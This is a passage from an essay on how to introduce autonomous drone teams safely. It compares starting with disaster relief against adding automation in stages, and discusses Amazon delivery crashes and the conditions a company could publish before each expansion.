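No test can show in advance that a new team will catch every problem, so it matters where the team is first used. Neogi and colleagues chose wildfire fighting and hurricane relief. An aircraft with an uncertain failure rate may still reduce the total danger there if the alternative is to send a crew into smoke or leave a stranded family without medicine. Delivering shampoo involves the same uncertainty for much less benefit. Emergency work is also closely supervised, and there may be nobody on the ground beneath a wildfire flight.

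Prinzel and colleagues also support gradual introduction, but by increasing automation in steps. They describe a progression from today's highly skilled pilot to one who flies a simpler aircraft, and later to a passenger who can act only in an emergency. The two approaches are compatible, since an operator could add automation in a familiar place or take proven automation to a new one. An operator that changes both at once will have trouble telling which change caused a failure.

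An obvious objection is that disasters disrupt what a distributed team relies on. Command links fail, maps are out of date, crews are tired, and helicopters fly low without a fixed plan. A family's desperate situation does not mean it has agreed to the risk of a relief drone flying overhead. Success in disasters also may not carry over to cities. A season of fire mapping could include a few hundred flights without one encountering a garden cable, which would leave the detection rate for cables unknown.

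The first part of this objection can guide the choice of task. Within disaster work, mapping a burned area with nobody in it exposes few people to a failure, while carrying supplies over a crowded shelter exposes many. Transfer is harder to address, and the solution is to count how often the drones encounter each kind of problem instead of how many flights they make. Before serving suburbs, a company could hang cables across a test yard and measure how many its drones detect in rain, low sun and wind.

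The spread of drone delivery also shows how quickly a rollout can move through its stages. The Waco accident happened in the month Amazon began commercial service there, and the Richardson crash came less than two months after service began in that city. Two cases are too few to show that new locations are more dangerous, but each new location has cables, walls and building sites that the company has not dealt with before. In August 2026, Amazon announced that it would expand to nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of the year. Amazon says such accidents are extremely rare, while AOPA has cited the Tolleson crashes to argue that the FAA is moving too fast with the proposed Part 108.

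Rarity alone can't settle this disagreement, because the company's growth changes how often a rare failure happens. The company could instead publish the conditions for each expansion before it begins, such as a minimum number of test cables its drones must detect, a maximum time to hold other flights after an unexplained loss, and no unresolved accidents of a kind more likely in the new area. If a drone then hit a cable in one suburb, the company would pause deliveries to yards with similar cables in every area until it knew why.
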